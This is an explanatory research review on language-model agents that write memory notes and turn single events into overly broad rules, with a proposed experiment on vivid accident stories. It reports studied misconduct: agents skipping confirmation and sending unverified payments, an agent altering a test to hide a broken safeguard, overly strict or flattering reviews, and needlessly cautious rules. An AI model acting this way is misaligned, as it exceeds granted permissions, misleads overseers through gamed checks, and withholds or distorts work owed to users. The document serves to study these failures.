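When a language model misjudges an accident, the mistake usually ends with the conversation, but an agent that writes notes for itself can carry the mistake into every later session. In experiments from 2026, agents often wrote rules much broader than the events behind them, even when nothing had gone wrong. Some of these rules made the agents too strict and others made them careless, depending mostly on what the user had asked for. Researchers don't yet know whether frightening stories lead to broader rules than dull ones.

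### From an event to a rule

Most agents that learn by writing repeat the same six steps. The file-deleting agent from the earlier example might go through them like this:

1. It acts, by deleting an old folder.
2. It observes the result, which is a complaint from a user whose only copy was in that folder.
3. It writes a lesson, such as "ask before deleting files that have no backup".
4. It merges the lesson with its older notes, often by rewriting them.
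5. In a later session, the software around the model retrieves either all the notes or the ones that seem most relevant.
6. The agent applies those notes to its new task.

A rule can become too broad at several points. The agent may write "ask before deleting anything" at the start, or it may write a rule about deleting backups and lose the mention of backups when it merges its notes. The software may retrieve the note for an unrelated task. *PersistBench*, a set of tests for memory problems, covers assistants that bring up a user's stored details in the wrong situation. Finally, the agent may apply a narrow note too broadly, for instance by asking before it renames a file.

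Two early versions of this loop were Reflexion (2023) and ExpeL (2024). In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a reflection and reads it before trying again. In ExpeL, an agent draws general lessons from past attempts. Among later methods, ReasoningBank stores distilled lessons without the records behind them, while ACE updates a "playbook" after every task. *Experience Memory Graph* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares failed attempts with successful ones and stores which action the agent should add, drop or change after a particular observation, so each correction keeps the condition under which it applies. The method helped agents complete simulated household and science tasks, but nobody has tried it on rules made after accidents.

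### Rewriting strips away the conditions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested the merging step under nearly ideal conditions. They used puzzles from ARC-AGI, a reasoning test in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. It then went through the same puzzles with the correct solutions in view and updated its notes after each one. After ten rounds of this, it could solve only about 54% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share that GPT-5.4 failed, but according to the detailed results it failed about 46%.)

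Repeatedly rewriting the notes seems to have contributed to the decline. Some decline was to be expected anyway, because the researchers had picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 happened to solve, and it doesn't solve the same ones every time. But when GPT-5.4 wrote its notes in a single pass over all 19 solutions, it still solved every puzzle. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average success fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

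Newer models had the same problem to varying degrees. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over their own notes, including the power to delete any note, and measured how many puzzles they solved:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

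All four models improved at first and then got worse. Each model's best score is partly luck because it is the highest of many measurements, so it is more reliable to compare the final score with the score without memory. In that comparison, two models ended up worse, one was unchanged, and Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its notes.

Some of the damage came from lessons that lost the conditions under which they were true. Zhang gives examples in *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web page about the study. In one puzzle, the solver has to recolour the largest object. GPT-5-mini's first note mentioned size, but after 50 rounds of rewriting, the note referred only to the maximum of an unspecified "numeric attribute". In a simulated science lab, an agent wrote that a lighter, fire or oven might be necessary for tasks that change a substance's state, even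 though many of those tasks require cooling.

Mixing different kinds of task made overgeneralisation worse. An agent that kept one memory for 15 science tasks accumulated overgeneralised notes about five times as fast as one that took notes only on its current task. A language model labelled the notes, so the figure is rough.

Zhang and colleagues also restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to its notes. It solved 43% of puzzles when it rewrote old notes, 50% when it could only add new ones, and 77% when it kept records of past puzzles and wrote no lessons. So rewriting caused some of the drop, but the model also lost information when it first turned a record into a lesson.

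These lessons came from colour puzzles, which contain nothing frightening, so dread can't explain why they became too broad. A lesson about an accident could lose its limits in the same way. In the earlier file example, if "ask before deleting files without a backup" loses "without a backup", the time the rule takes up rises from 100 minutes a year to 5,000. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test rules about harm, and the notes that failed in their study were mostly useless rather than too cautious.

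### Small permissions that become general ones

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied how agents write and apply notes. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and five versions of Anthropic's Claude. In each experiment, a model first had a harmless session with a scripted user and wrote a note about it. The model then began a new session with the note loaded and received a task to which the note should not have applied. For comparison, the model also did the task with no memory, or with a full transcript of the first session instead of the note.

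The transcript helps to separate two kinds of error. An agent writes a memory too broadly if the memory, as written, covers situations in which the lesson isn't justified. It reads a memory too broadly if it applies the lesson in a situation that the memory doesn't cover and in which the lesson isn't justified. A transcript records exactly what happened, so it covers the same situations in which the lesson is justified, and any misuse of it must come from reading it too broadly.

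Suppose a user lets an agent skip confirmation for file clean-ups, which make up 70% of its later tasks, and the agent records this permission in a note that it later follows exactly. If the note limits the permission to clean-ups, the agent will do no harm. If the note omits that limit, the agent will also skip confirmation on the other 30% of tasks.

In the main experiment on permissions, users asked for small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The later tasks were simulated but had much higher stakes. The table shows how often each Claude model took a risky step without asking the user, averaged over 200 such tasks:

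| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

In one case, Sonnet 4.6 deleted some test results and noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". It later sent about $1.2 million in supplier payments to an unverified account in all ten runs with that note, but questioned the account in every run without it.

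A judge model compared 599 of the notes with what the user had said and rated 93% as broader than the instruction. But the narrower notes weren't safe either. In one analysis, they led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote general rules much less often than the Claude models, but its notes still made it less careful. For Opus 4.8, a transcript did as much harm as a note, so reading a record too broadly can be enough to cause the problem, even if no one has written a broad rule. In other models, the gap between notes and transcripts isn't an exact measure of over-broad writing, because a short note is also easier to act on than a long transcript.

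Agents applied procedures, as well as permissions, too broadly. In another experiment, they repaired outdated tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. The code was right, so changing the tests was correct. Later they faced a test that had correctly caught a broken safeguard. After ten repair sessions, Sonnet 5 altered this test to hide the fault 82% of the time when it had its own notes, compared with 3% without memory and about 1% with transcripts. In one case, the hidden fault gave unknown users administrator rights.

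### Do agents really follow their notes?

A rule can't do much damage if the agent ignores it, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, 2026) found that agents often ignore their own lessons. In tests of four systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank, agents usually did much worse when the researchers removed records of past attempts from memory or replaced them with unrelated ones. Doing the same to the written lessons made little difference.

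In ReasoningBank, agents did worse on web tasks without the lessons, but hardly any worse when meaningless symbols replaced the lessons' text. The agents seemed to benefit from having some text in that position, whatever it contained.

This seems to conflict with the results of Liang and colleagues, whose agents mostly responded more strongly to notes than to transcripts. The kind of note probably explains much of the difference. A vague tip about solving a problem leaves the agent to work out what to do, whereas "don't ask for confirmation" is an instruction it can follow directly. Zhao and colleagues also used a different measure, task success, which can stay the same even if the agent's behaviour changes. Rules made after accidents are usually direct instructions, so agents will probably follow them.

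### Users who describe being harmed

Another part of *The Memory Trap* is the closest test of how agents respond to a story of harm. Users described a setback caused by feedback that had let errors through, such as a failed exam or a report that someone had approved without checking. They were frustrated that people had reassured them when they needed correction. The model wrote a note after the conversation, and in later sessions it reviewed work that the user claimed as their own.

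That work included 40 arguments that two judge models had agreed were sound. Without memory, none of the five Claude models claimed to find a flaw in more than 4% of them. With the notes, Opus 4.7 wrongly claimed a flaw in about 60%, up from about 1%. The rate was 65% for Sonnet 5, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 became only slightly stricter.

In one example, a student complained that teachers had let vague steps pass, and Opus 4.7 wrote a note that included the rule "Rigor over reassurance". When it reviewed a sound business argument with such notes in memory, it accused the writer of attacking a position nobody held. Without memory, it praised the same passage.

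A stricter review might be worth the false alarms if it caught more real errors. Without memory, Fable 5 missed 19% of flawed arguments. If ten of every hundred arguments were flawed and the notes let Fable 5 catch all of them, which is a generous assumption, it would catch about two more flawed arguments and wrongly criticise about 45 more sound ones. By the break-even test, the extra strictness would be worthwhile only if missing a flaw were at least 24 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true for a nuclear power station's safety case, but probably not for a student essay.

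The effect was much smaller where the reviewer could check correctness more objectively. All five Claude models graded strong solutions to mathematics olympiad problems lower, but by at most 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3. The result for arguments depends on a model's judgement of whether a review asserts a flaw, and even a sound argument about business strategy usually has something to criticise. The notes clearly made the models stricter, but the 60% figure may not apply to other kinds of work.

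It is also unclear how much of the change came from the story. In the same message, the users told the model that lax feedback had hurt them and made clear that they wanted strict feedback. A calm request for strict feedback might have had the same effect. To find out, researchers would need to compare the full message with a version containing only the request.

A partial answer comes from another group of users, who also described painful events, such as losing a pet or a job, but asked for kindness. The notes from those conversations made the models too lenient. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%, and missed 29% of the errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22%. So a sad story alone doesn't make these models stricter. Whether they become stricter or more lenient seems to depend on what the user wants, which is probably also why Shin and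 colleagues found that emotional users got more encouragement for risky plans they had already chosen.

Both kinds of note also turned one conversation into a general policy. About 92% of the notes from users who wanted strictness contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, compared with 48% of the notes from users who wanted kindness. An agent can reasonably remember that a user wants strict feedback, but it is a mistake to treat that request as evidence that the user's work is wrong.

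Liang and colleagues designed all these later tasks to fall outside the note's proper scope, so the results don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. The conversations were also short and scripted, whereas real agents retrieve notes from much longer histories.

### When past decisions act as rules

An agent can also follow an unwritten rule by copying earlier decisions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested this with refund and insurance requests. A model read a written policy, a new request and three similar past cases, each marked approved or denied. The requests were close calls, which the main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases.

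One customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its multiplayer mode. The customer had played for three hours, one hour over the limit for a guaranteed refund, so the decision was discretionary. DeepSeek never approved the request in six attempts when the three past cases were marked "deny". When the researchers changed only those three words to "approve", it approved all six times.

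The past cases were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. Some had details that supported approval under the policy, and others had details that supported denial. Yao and colleagues combined both kinds with different recorded decisions, including decisions that contradicted the facts. These are DeepSeek's approval rates for 65 requests under nine policies based on those of real organisations:

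| Recorded decision on past cases | Facts of past cases support approval | Facts of past cases support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

With no past cases, the approval rate was 55%. Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 38.5 percentage points in one column and 44.9 in the other, an average of about 42. Across all the models and sets of policies in the main experiments, the average increase ranged from about 31 to 54 points.

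The facts of the other cases had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, DeepSeek approved a request 26 points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. The request may have looked weaker next to stronger ones. The drop was about as large for requests that human annotators would have approved as for those they would have denied, so it doesn't look like a sensible correction for requests that fell short of the policy.

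For rules made after an accident, the recorded decisions matter more. If an agent finds in its records that a manager refused several requests just after an accident, it may refuse similar borderline requests even when the facts have changed. But a past decision mostly affects cases that closely resemble it, unlike a written ban, which applies equally to every case it covers. In one experiment, switching the decisions in past cases moved approval by 43 points when those cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Switching them had little or no effect on requests that DeepSeek always denied.

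A mistaken decision can still spread if the agent stores its own output and copies it later. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that agents tended to repeat the outputs of similar stored cases, including wrong ones. In their tests, an agent answering questions about health records was right 17% of the time with a fixed memory, 13% when it stored everything it did, and 39% when it stored only its correct answers. Most of these tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, but the tendency to follow similar cases resembles what Yao and colleagues found in much newer models.

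### When the record of a failure makes it more likely

One might expect an agent that has just seen an action fail to become wary of it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite in six very small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models chose a tool call, which is a command to another program, and then saw the call fail with an error message. Gumaan measured how the record of the failure affected the chance of repeating the call:

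G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + failure).

Here π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes the call a after reading the text C. If the model learns from the failure, the second probability is smaller than the first and G is positive. G was negative on average in all six models. The record made each token, or fragment of text, in the failed call about 2.8 times as likely. Among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

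To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that did not indicate success or failure. Most of the increase remained. About 83% of the increase came from having the failed call's text in view, because language models tend to repeat text they have just read. The error message had little effect in either direction.

Simply deleting the record didn't help, because the model was then back in the situation that had led to the mistake and often repeated it.

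These models are far smaller than those behind commercial agents, and the tendency to copy the failed call weakened as the models got larger, so the result is poor evidence about current agents. It does suggest a risk for any system that stores accounts of accidents word for word. A detailed account includes the dangerous command, and a weak model that reads it might become more likely to issue that command.

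### Does the vividness of the story matter?

None of these studies directly tests whether vivid stories distort the rules that agents write. A direct test would vary how vividly an accident is described, keep its frequency and severity the same, and compare the resulting rules.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, came closest by varying how vividly they described the options in a decision. They gave three small models choices about moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts between personal duties. They then reworded the option that the model had originally rejected to make it more vivid without changing the facts. For example, "censor the post" became "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". They also checked how often plain rewording changed the model's choice:

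| Model | Choice changed after vivid wording | Choice changed after plain rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.0% | 14.0% |

Vivid wording changed the models' choices no more often than ordinary rewording did. But retelling the situation to emphasise particular values, such as caring for others, changed 36% to 47% of choices, about twice as many as ordinary rewording.

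Vividness may still have had a small effect. The models were somewhat more likely to change their choice with a large shift in preference after vivid wording than after plain rewording. The vivid versions were also quite mild, nothing like a colleague's account of losing a year of work. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were choosing between options, not learning from an accident.

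There is better evidence that users' reactions matter. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) filled agents' memories with a mix of good and misleading advice, some of it written as personal notes and forum posts. It varied the feedback agents received, but not how vivid the advice was. When simulated users punished cautious answers and rewarded risky ones, Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe answers 90% of the time by the third round, compared with 81% without such feedback.

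This evidence suggests that an agent may well write too broad a rule after hearing about an accident, because agents also do this after dull events. If the person telling the story demands strictness, the rule will probably be too strict. There is little reason yet to think that vivid details would make the rule much broader or stricter if the agent had the same facts and the same request.

In practice, though, a vivid story would probably change what people ask an agent to do. A manager who has just read a gripping account of lost files is more likely to tell an agent never to delete anything. The agents that Liang and colleagues tested often turned a remark about one occasion into a standing rule. Vividness could therefore distort an agent's rules through the people who instruct it, even if the agent gives a vivid story no more weight than a plain one.

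## How could one measure whether a rule weighs severity correctly?

Testing directly whether vivid stories distort agents' rules requires measuring how much weight a rule gives to a harm. The rule's wording doesn't show this, because "always ask before deleting a file" may be far too cautious in one office and right in another.

### The overweighting ratio

The overweighting ratio compares the break-even probability with what an agent does:

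overweighting ratio = break-even probability / lowest probability at which the agent still takes the precaution.

In the file example, asking a person takes half a minute and a harmful deletion takes 500 minutes to fix, so the break-even probability of harm is 0.1%. Suppose researchers give an agent four folders and state the chance of harm per deletion in each: 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. They then divide the break-even probability by the lowest probability at which the agent still asks, and a ratio of 1 means its caution is proportionate. An agent that asks at 0.01% but not at 0.001% has a ratio of 0.1/0.01, or 10, and gives the harm too much weight. If it asks at 1% but not at 0.1%, the ratio is about 0.1, and it gives the harm too little weight.

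The stated risks of the folders in this example are a factor of ten apart, so the agent's switching point could be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.01%, and the ratio anywhere from 10 to 100. Smaller steps would narrow both ranges. A model may also choose differently each time, so a better test would run each folder many times and find the risk at which the agent asks half the time. Some agents may ask even when the stated risk is zero, in which case they have no switching point and the result to report is that probability made no difference to their choices.

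The closest existing test is in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), where a model either acts on its own prediction or hands the decision to a person. In one part, a mistake is penalized four times as heavily as handing over, so the model should hand over whenever it is less than 75% sure. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time. Telling it the penalties raised this to 63.9%, letting it reason first left it almost unchanged at 61.9%, and doing both raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini reached 87.1% with both.

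The overweighting ratio shows which way a model errs, unlike the share of right choices, which can be the same for a model that hands over too often and one that hands over too rarely. The break-even chance of a mistake in this test was 25%, so the results are weak evidence about rare harms.

### What a ratio of 10 can mean

An agent may have a high ratio because it misjudges the probability, because it exaggerates the severity, or because it is cautious on purpose. If it is right about the cost of the precaution and how well it works, these multiply:

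ratio = (believed probability / true probability) × (believed severity / true severity) × deliberate margin.

An agent with a ratio of 10 might overestimate the probability of harm tenfold, or estimate that a harmful deletion takes 5,000 minutes to fix. It might also overestimate the probability twofold and the severity fivefold, or estimate both correctly and apply a tenfold safety margin. Its behaviour would be the same in every case, so researchers need a separate task to measure each factor.

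To test how the agent judges probability, one could have it read the log and forecast how many of the next 10,000 deletions will do harm, without deciding anything. To test how it judges severity, one could have it choose between one harmful deletion and the loss of some number of minutes of routine work, with both outcomes certain. The number of minutes at which its choice switches is its estimate of L, the size of the harm. The agent should see several accidents side by side, because models' ratings of a single loss barely reflect its size.

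Researchers could detect deliberate caution by giving the agent the correct figures and asking it to state any safety margin before it decides. An agent can invent a reason afterwards, so they should also change the facts that would justify a margin. Caution about permanent losses should shrink when a backup makes the loss recoverable, and caution about an uncertain probability should shrink when the record grows from 1,000 cases to 100,000. If the margin stays the same, the stated reason probably isn't the real one.

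### A proposed experiment with matched stories

The following experiment is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. An agent reads a log of 10,000 deletions, two of them harmful, and writes a standing instruction for its later sessions. The log states that each harmful deletion took 500 minutes to fix and that 200 of the files, including both harmful cases, had no backup. Every agent sees these same facts. Only the account of one deletion changes:

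| Version | Account of one harmful deletion | Account of one harmless deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One line | One line |
| Vivid accident | 200-word gripping story | One line |
| Neutral story | 200 words of dull detail | One line |
| Vivid good outcome | One line | 200-word gripping story |

The main comparison is between the vivid accident and the neutral story, which describe the same event at the same length. If the neutral story also leads to stricter rules than the plain line, length or emphasis matters too. The vivid good outcome could be a deletion that freed up disk space minutes before a deadline. If that story makes rules laxer, vividness distorts rules in both directions.

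Writing the stories would be the hardest part. A vivid account of someone in tears at three in the morning suggests that the loss was worse than 500 minutes, and distress is itself a harm, so every version of the log should state what the 500 minutes include. Before the experiment, other readers should estimate from each account how long the repair took and how often such accidents happen. If the vivid and neutral accounts lead to different estimates, the researchers should rewrite them. Nobody in the stories should ask for stricter rules, since agents tend to do what users want. The researchers should also invent the incidents and leave psychology out of the prompt, because a model may behave differently when told it is in a famous experiment.

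Researchers would then measure what the rule requires, such as a warning, a question or a complete ban. They would also measure its scope by applying the rule to the original log and counting the deletions it covers. "Ask when there is no backup" covers 200, and "always ask" covers 10,000. Whoever does the counting shouldn't know which story the agent read.

The last measure is the agent's later behaviour. In new sessions, the agent would get its note and a series of folders with stated risks from 0.001% to 1%, and its handling of them would give its overweighting ratio. Some agents should get the full log instead of the note, as in the Memory Trap study, to help separate a badly written rule from a badly applied one. Others should get neither, to show how cautious the model is by default.

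### How many notes would it take?

Suppose that 30% of agents still ask at a risk of 0.01% after reading the neutral story, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 40% after the vivid one. The usual formula for the number of notes needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Here,

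n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353.

With four versions, that makes about 1,400 notes. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,370 notes in each group.

The 353 notes in each group have to be different, because testing one note 353 times would mostly show what that note does. If runs with the same note have a correlation of 0.5 in whether the agent asks, testing each note ten times reduces the requirement to about 194 notes per group, or 1,940 runs. At that correlation, each group needs at least about 177 notes, however many times each one is tested.

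In the test-repair experiment by Liang and colleagues, Opus 4.8 hid the fault in 7% of runs after one repair session, 8% after five, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so chance differences between runs can't explain the drop from 41% to 18%. But each set of runs used only six notes, so one or two unusual notes could explain it. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the 600 runs as independent samples of notes.

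The stories need to vary too. If all 353 notes in a group came from one gripping story, the result might apply only to that story. With 30 matched sets of stories, each version of each story would need about 12 notes. If stories differ a lot in their effects, even 30 sets may be too few.

### Why reading the notes is not enough

Reading the rules would take much less work than testing behaviour, but when Liang and colleagues rated notes for scope, the ratings did not consistently predict how often agents took unsafe actions. They used a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. The ratings were fairly consistent, since two other models agreed with the main judge to within one level on at least 94% of notes.

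Notes can also change behaviour that they don't mention. In another version of the experiment, the user told the agent only to "prioritize speed here", not to stop asking for confirmation. With its notes from those sessions, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 51% to 72% of later high-stakes tasks, compared with less than 1% without memory. In coding tasks where an optional check would have revealed a problem, the notes about speed led to unsafe actions slightly more often than the notes about confirmation (72% against 66%). Someone reviewing notes for permission to skip checks could easily approve one that mentions only speed.

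The effect of a note also depends on the later task. When Sonnet 4.6 had to carry out a batch of decisions that someone had supposedly reviewed, it acted unsafely about 83% of the time, whether it had a note or a transcript. On tasks with a single decision, notes led to unsafe actions at least four times as often as transcripts did.

Reading a rule is still the best way to find out what went wrong in it, for example that it lost the words "without a backup". To measure the overweighting ratio, researchers have to watch what the agent does.

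### Scoring forecasts of rare harms

The probability task requires a way to score forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score used here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both scores are proper, and lower is better for both, but they treat rare events very differently.

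Suppose a harm has a 1-in-1,000 chance and happens exactly once in 1,000 cases. These are the total scores for forecasters who gave the same probability every time:

| Forecast | Total Brier score | Total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | Infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.31 |
| 0.1% (correct) | 0.9990 | 7.91 |
| 1% | 1.0800 | 14.65 |

If a harm occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases, a forecaster who says it is impossible gets a Brier score only 0.1% worse than one who gives the right probability, and better than one who overestimates it tenfold, at 1%. Yet the overestimate can lead to better decisions. If each harm wasted 5,000 minutes, an office that believed the 1% forecast would always ask and spend 500 minutes doing so over the 1,000 cases, while one that believed the forecast of 0 would never ask and would lose 5,000 minutes.

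MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a small error in the forecast has the same effect on the Brier score whether the true probability, p, is 0.1% or 50%. Its effect on the logarithmic score is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so it is about 250 times as large at 0.1% as at 50%. MacKay also describes a proper score for rare events such as earthquakes, in which a forecaster who gives a probability of q is paid 1 − q and loses −ln q if there is an earthquake. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten reduces the payment from almost 1 to 0.9, but it also reduces the loss if there is an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3.

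To avoid an infinite penalty, researchers sometimes set a floor under the probability before taking the logarithm. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves that this makes the score improper. With a floor of 0.001, a forecast of 0 gets the same penalty as a forecast of 0.001 if the harm happens, and a slightly better score if it doesn't. A forecaster therefore gets the best average score by answering 0 for any harm rarer than about 1 in 370, even though these rare harms are the ones the test is about.

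Averaging over different kinds of question can also hide poor judgement about rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance of a yes and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only guess at the others has an average Brier score of 0.125. One who has no particular knowledge of the rare events but does somewhat better than guessing on the others gets a lower, and therefore better, score of about 0.1. Rare harms should therefore have their own score.

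Calibration, which compares forecasts with how often the events happen, can mislead too. If there are 100 candidates for pope, a forecast that gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting calibration, the Brier score and the logarithmic score together.

No scoring rule can make up for a lack of data. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 cases on average, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a forecaster who put the probability at 0 would then get a perfect score. Mistakes in the record can also inflate the count. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of harmless deletions as harmful, 1,000 deletions will appear to include about eleven harmful ones instead of one.

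Forecasts of severity raise a similar problem, because a few huge losses can make up much of the total. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) scored models' forecasts of quantities with both a Brier score, for whether the quantity would pass a single threshold, and the continuous ranked probability score, which covers the whole range of possible values. More capable models did better on the Brier score (a correlation of 0.50 across 28 models) but worse on the other score for the same forecasts, because they were worse at the extreme high end. A test of whether an agent can predict the size of a loss should therefore score the whole range.

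### Estimating how often a model does something rare

The true p is also hard to find when the harm is something the model itself rarely does. According to Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, researchers who simply run the model repeatedly would need about a million samples to estimate a 1-in-100,000 behaviour reliably. Smaller tests can make a model look safe when it isn't. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests. It responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, but to 74% at least once when it answered each 10,000 times.

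Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. Lieder and colleagues had used the same method to explain why people imagine disasters so often. Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the answers to correct for this. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

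Liu and colleagues left the model unchanged. Partway through sampling, their method copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drops some of the others, then adjusts how much each answer counts so that the estimate stays correct on average. In one test, the true probability was about 1.2 in 100,000, and the average over 40 runs with the better settings came within 5% of it. Individual runs varied by more than the estimate, so one run would not be enough. Researchers can reuse the samples if they later decide that milder answers also count as harmful. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition this way, the estimates from their better settings were off by 1% to 2%, while those from two rival methods were about 60% too low.

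Both methods need access to the model's internals. For closed models, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into more likely steps. If 10% of answers pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second, and 10% of those pass a third, an answer has a 0.1% chance of passing all three. The paper uses this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. But a formula generated the prompts, so the results are useful for comparing models but don't show how often real users get such answers.

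Two other studies have extended what small tests can show. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the riskiest queries in a small test to predict what would happen with up to a thousand times as many queries. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, added confidence intervals, though only for a tiny model that writes children's stories.

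Choosing among such methods again involves a judgement about which errors are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score with an adjustable setting, α. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the penalty is

∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, taken from t = p to t = q,

where ε is a tiny number that keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is 0. With α = 0, this is ordinary squared error, and an estimate ten times too high gets 100 times the penalty of one ten times too low. With α = 1.5, the two penalties are about equal. With α = 2, the low estimate gets almost five times the penalty of the high one. The score is proper at every setting, so exaggerating never improves on the true probability.

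In Parulekar and Liu's tests, a method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates counted more than overestimates, and a less biased method usually did best when both errors counted about equally. They tested only very small models, on probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

None of these studies measured how often an agent's own rule causes or prevents harm over a long task. This matters less for the matched-story experiment, because the researchers set the risk in each folder.

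### When people disagree about severity

The overweighting ratio depends on L, and people may put very different numbers on the same loss. Suppose one person says a harmful deletion is as bad as losing 100 minutes and another says 5,000. The break-even probability is then 0.5% for the first and 0.01% for the second. An agent that stops asking below 0.01% has a ratio of 50 by the first person's estimate and 1 by the second's. Reporting both ratios is better than averaging them, which would hide the disagreement.

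Disagreement about how bad a loss is often doesn't affect the decision. When 0.02% of deletions are harmful, "always ask" is better than never asking only if a harmful deletion is worse than losing 2,500 minutes. For files without a backup, where the risk is 1%, asking is worthwhile if the loss is worse than 50 minutes. Someone who puts the loss at 100 minutes and someone who puts it at 2,000 should therefore both reject "always ask" and accept a rule of asking only about files without a backup.

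This calculation also makes the question easier to answer. Few people can say from scratch how many minutes a lost file is worth, but a manager who wants to keep "always ask" can say whether preventing one loss is worth more than 2,500 minutes of other people's time. The people who would lose the files and the people who would have to answer the questions should both have a say in the answer, ideally before anyone reads a vivid account of the accident.

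The effect of vividness can be measured even if nobody agrees on L, the loss from a harmful deletion. Suppose agents ask before deleting when the risk of harm is at least 0.1% after the neutral story, and at least 0.02% after the vivid one. L is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when one overweighting ratio is divided by the other. In this example, agents give the harm five times as much weight after the vivid story as after the neutral one.

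## How could an agent be trained to weigh severity in proportion?

An agent may be too cautious after an accident because its memory holds mostly accidents, because its rule covers too many cases, or because its training never penalized needless precautions. Each cause needs a different remedy, and researchers have tried several on language models, mostly with puzzles, web tasks and harmful requests. None of the tests described here measured whether an agent writes more proportionate rules after an accident.

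### Correcting for selective memory

A program that learns by trial and error can store its experiences and train on them again, which engineers call experience replay. If it picks them at random, it seldom sees the unusual ones. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, made a game-playing program replay surprising experiences more often. The priority p_i of an experience was the size of the program's prediction error plus a small constant, and the chance of replaying it was

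P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α,

where the sum runs over all stored experiences. With α = 0 all experiences are equally likely, and a higher α favours the surprising ones.

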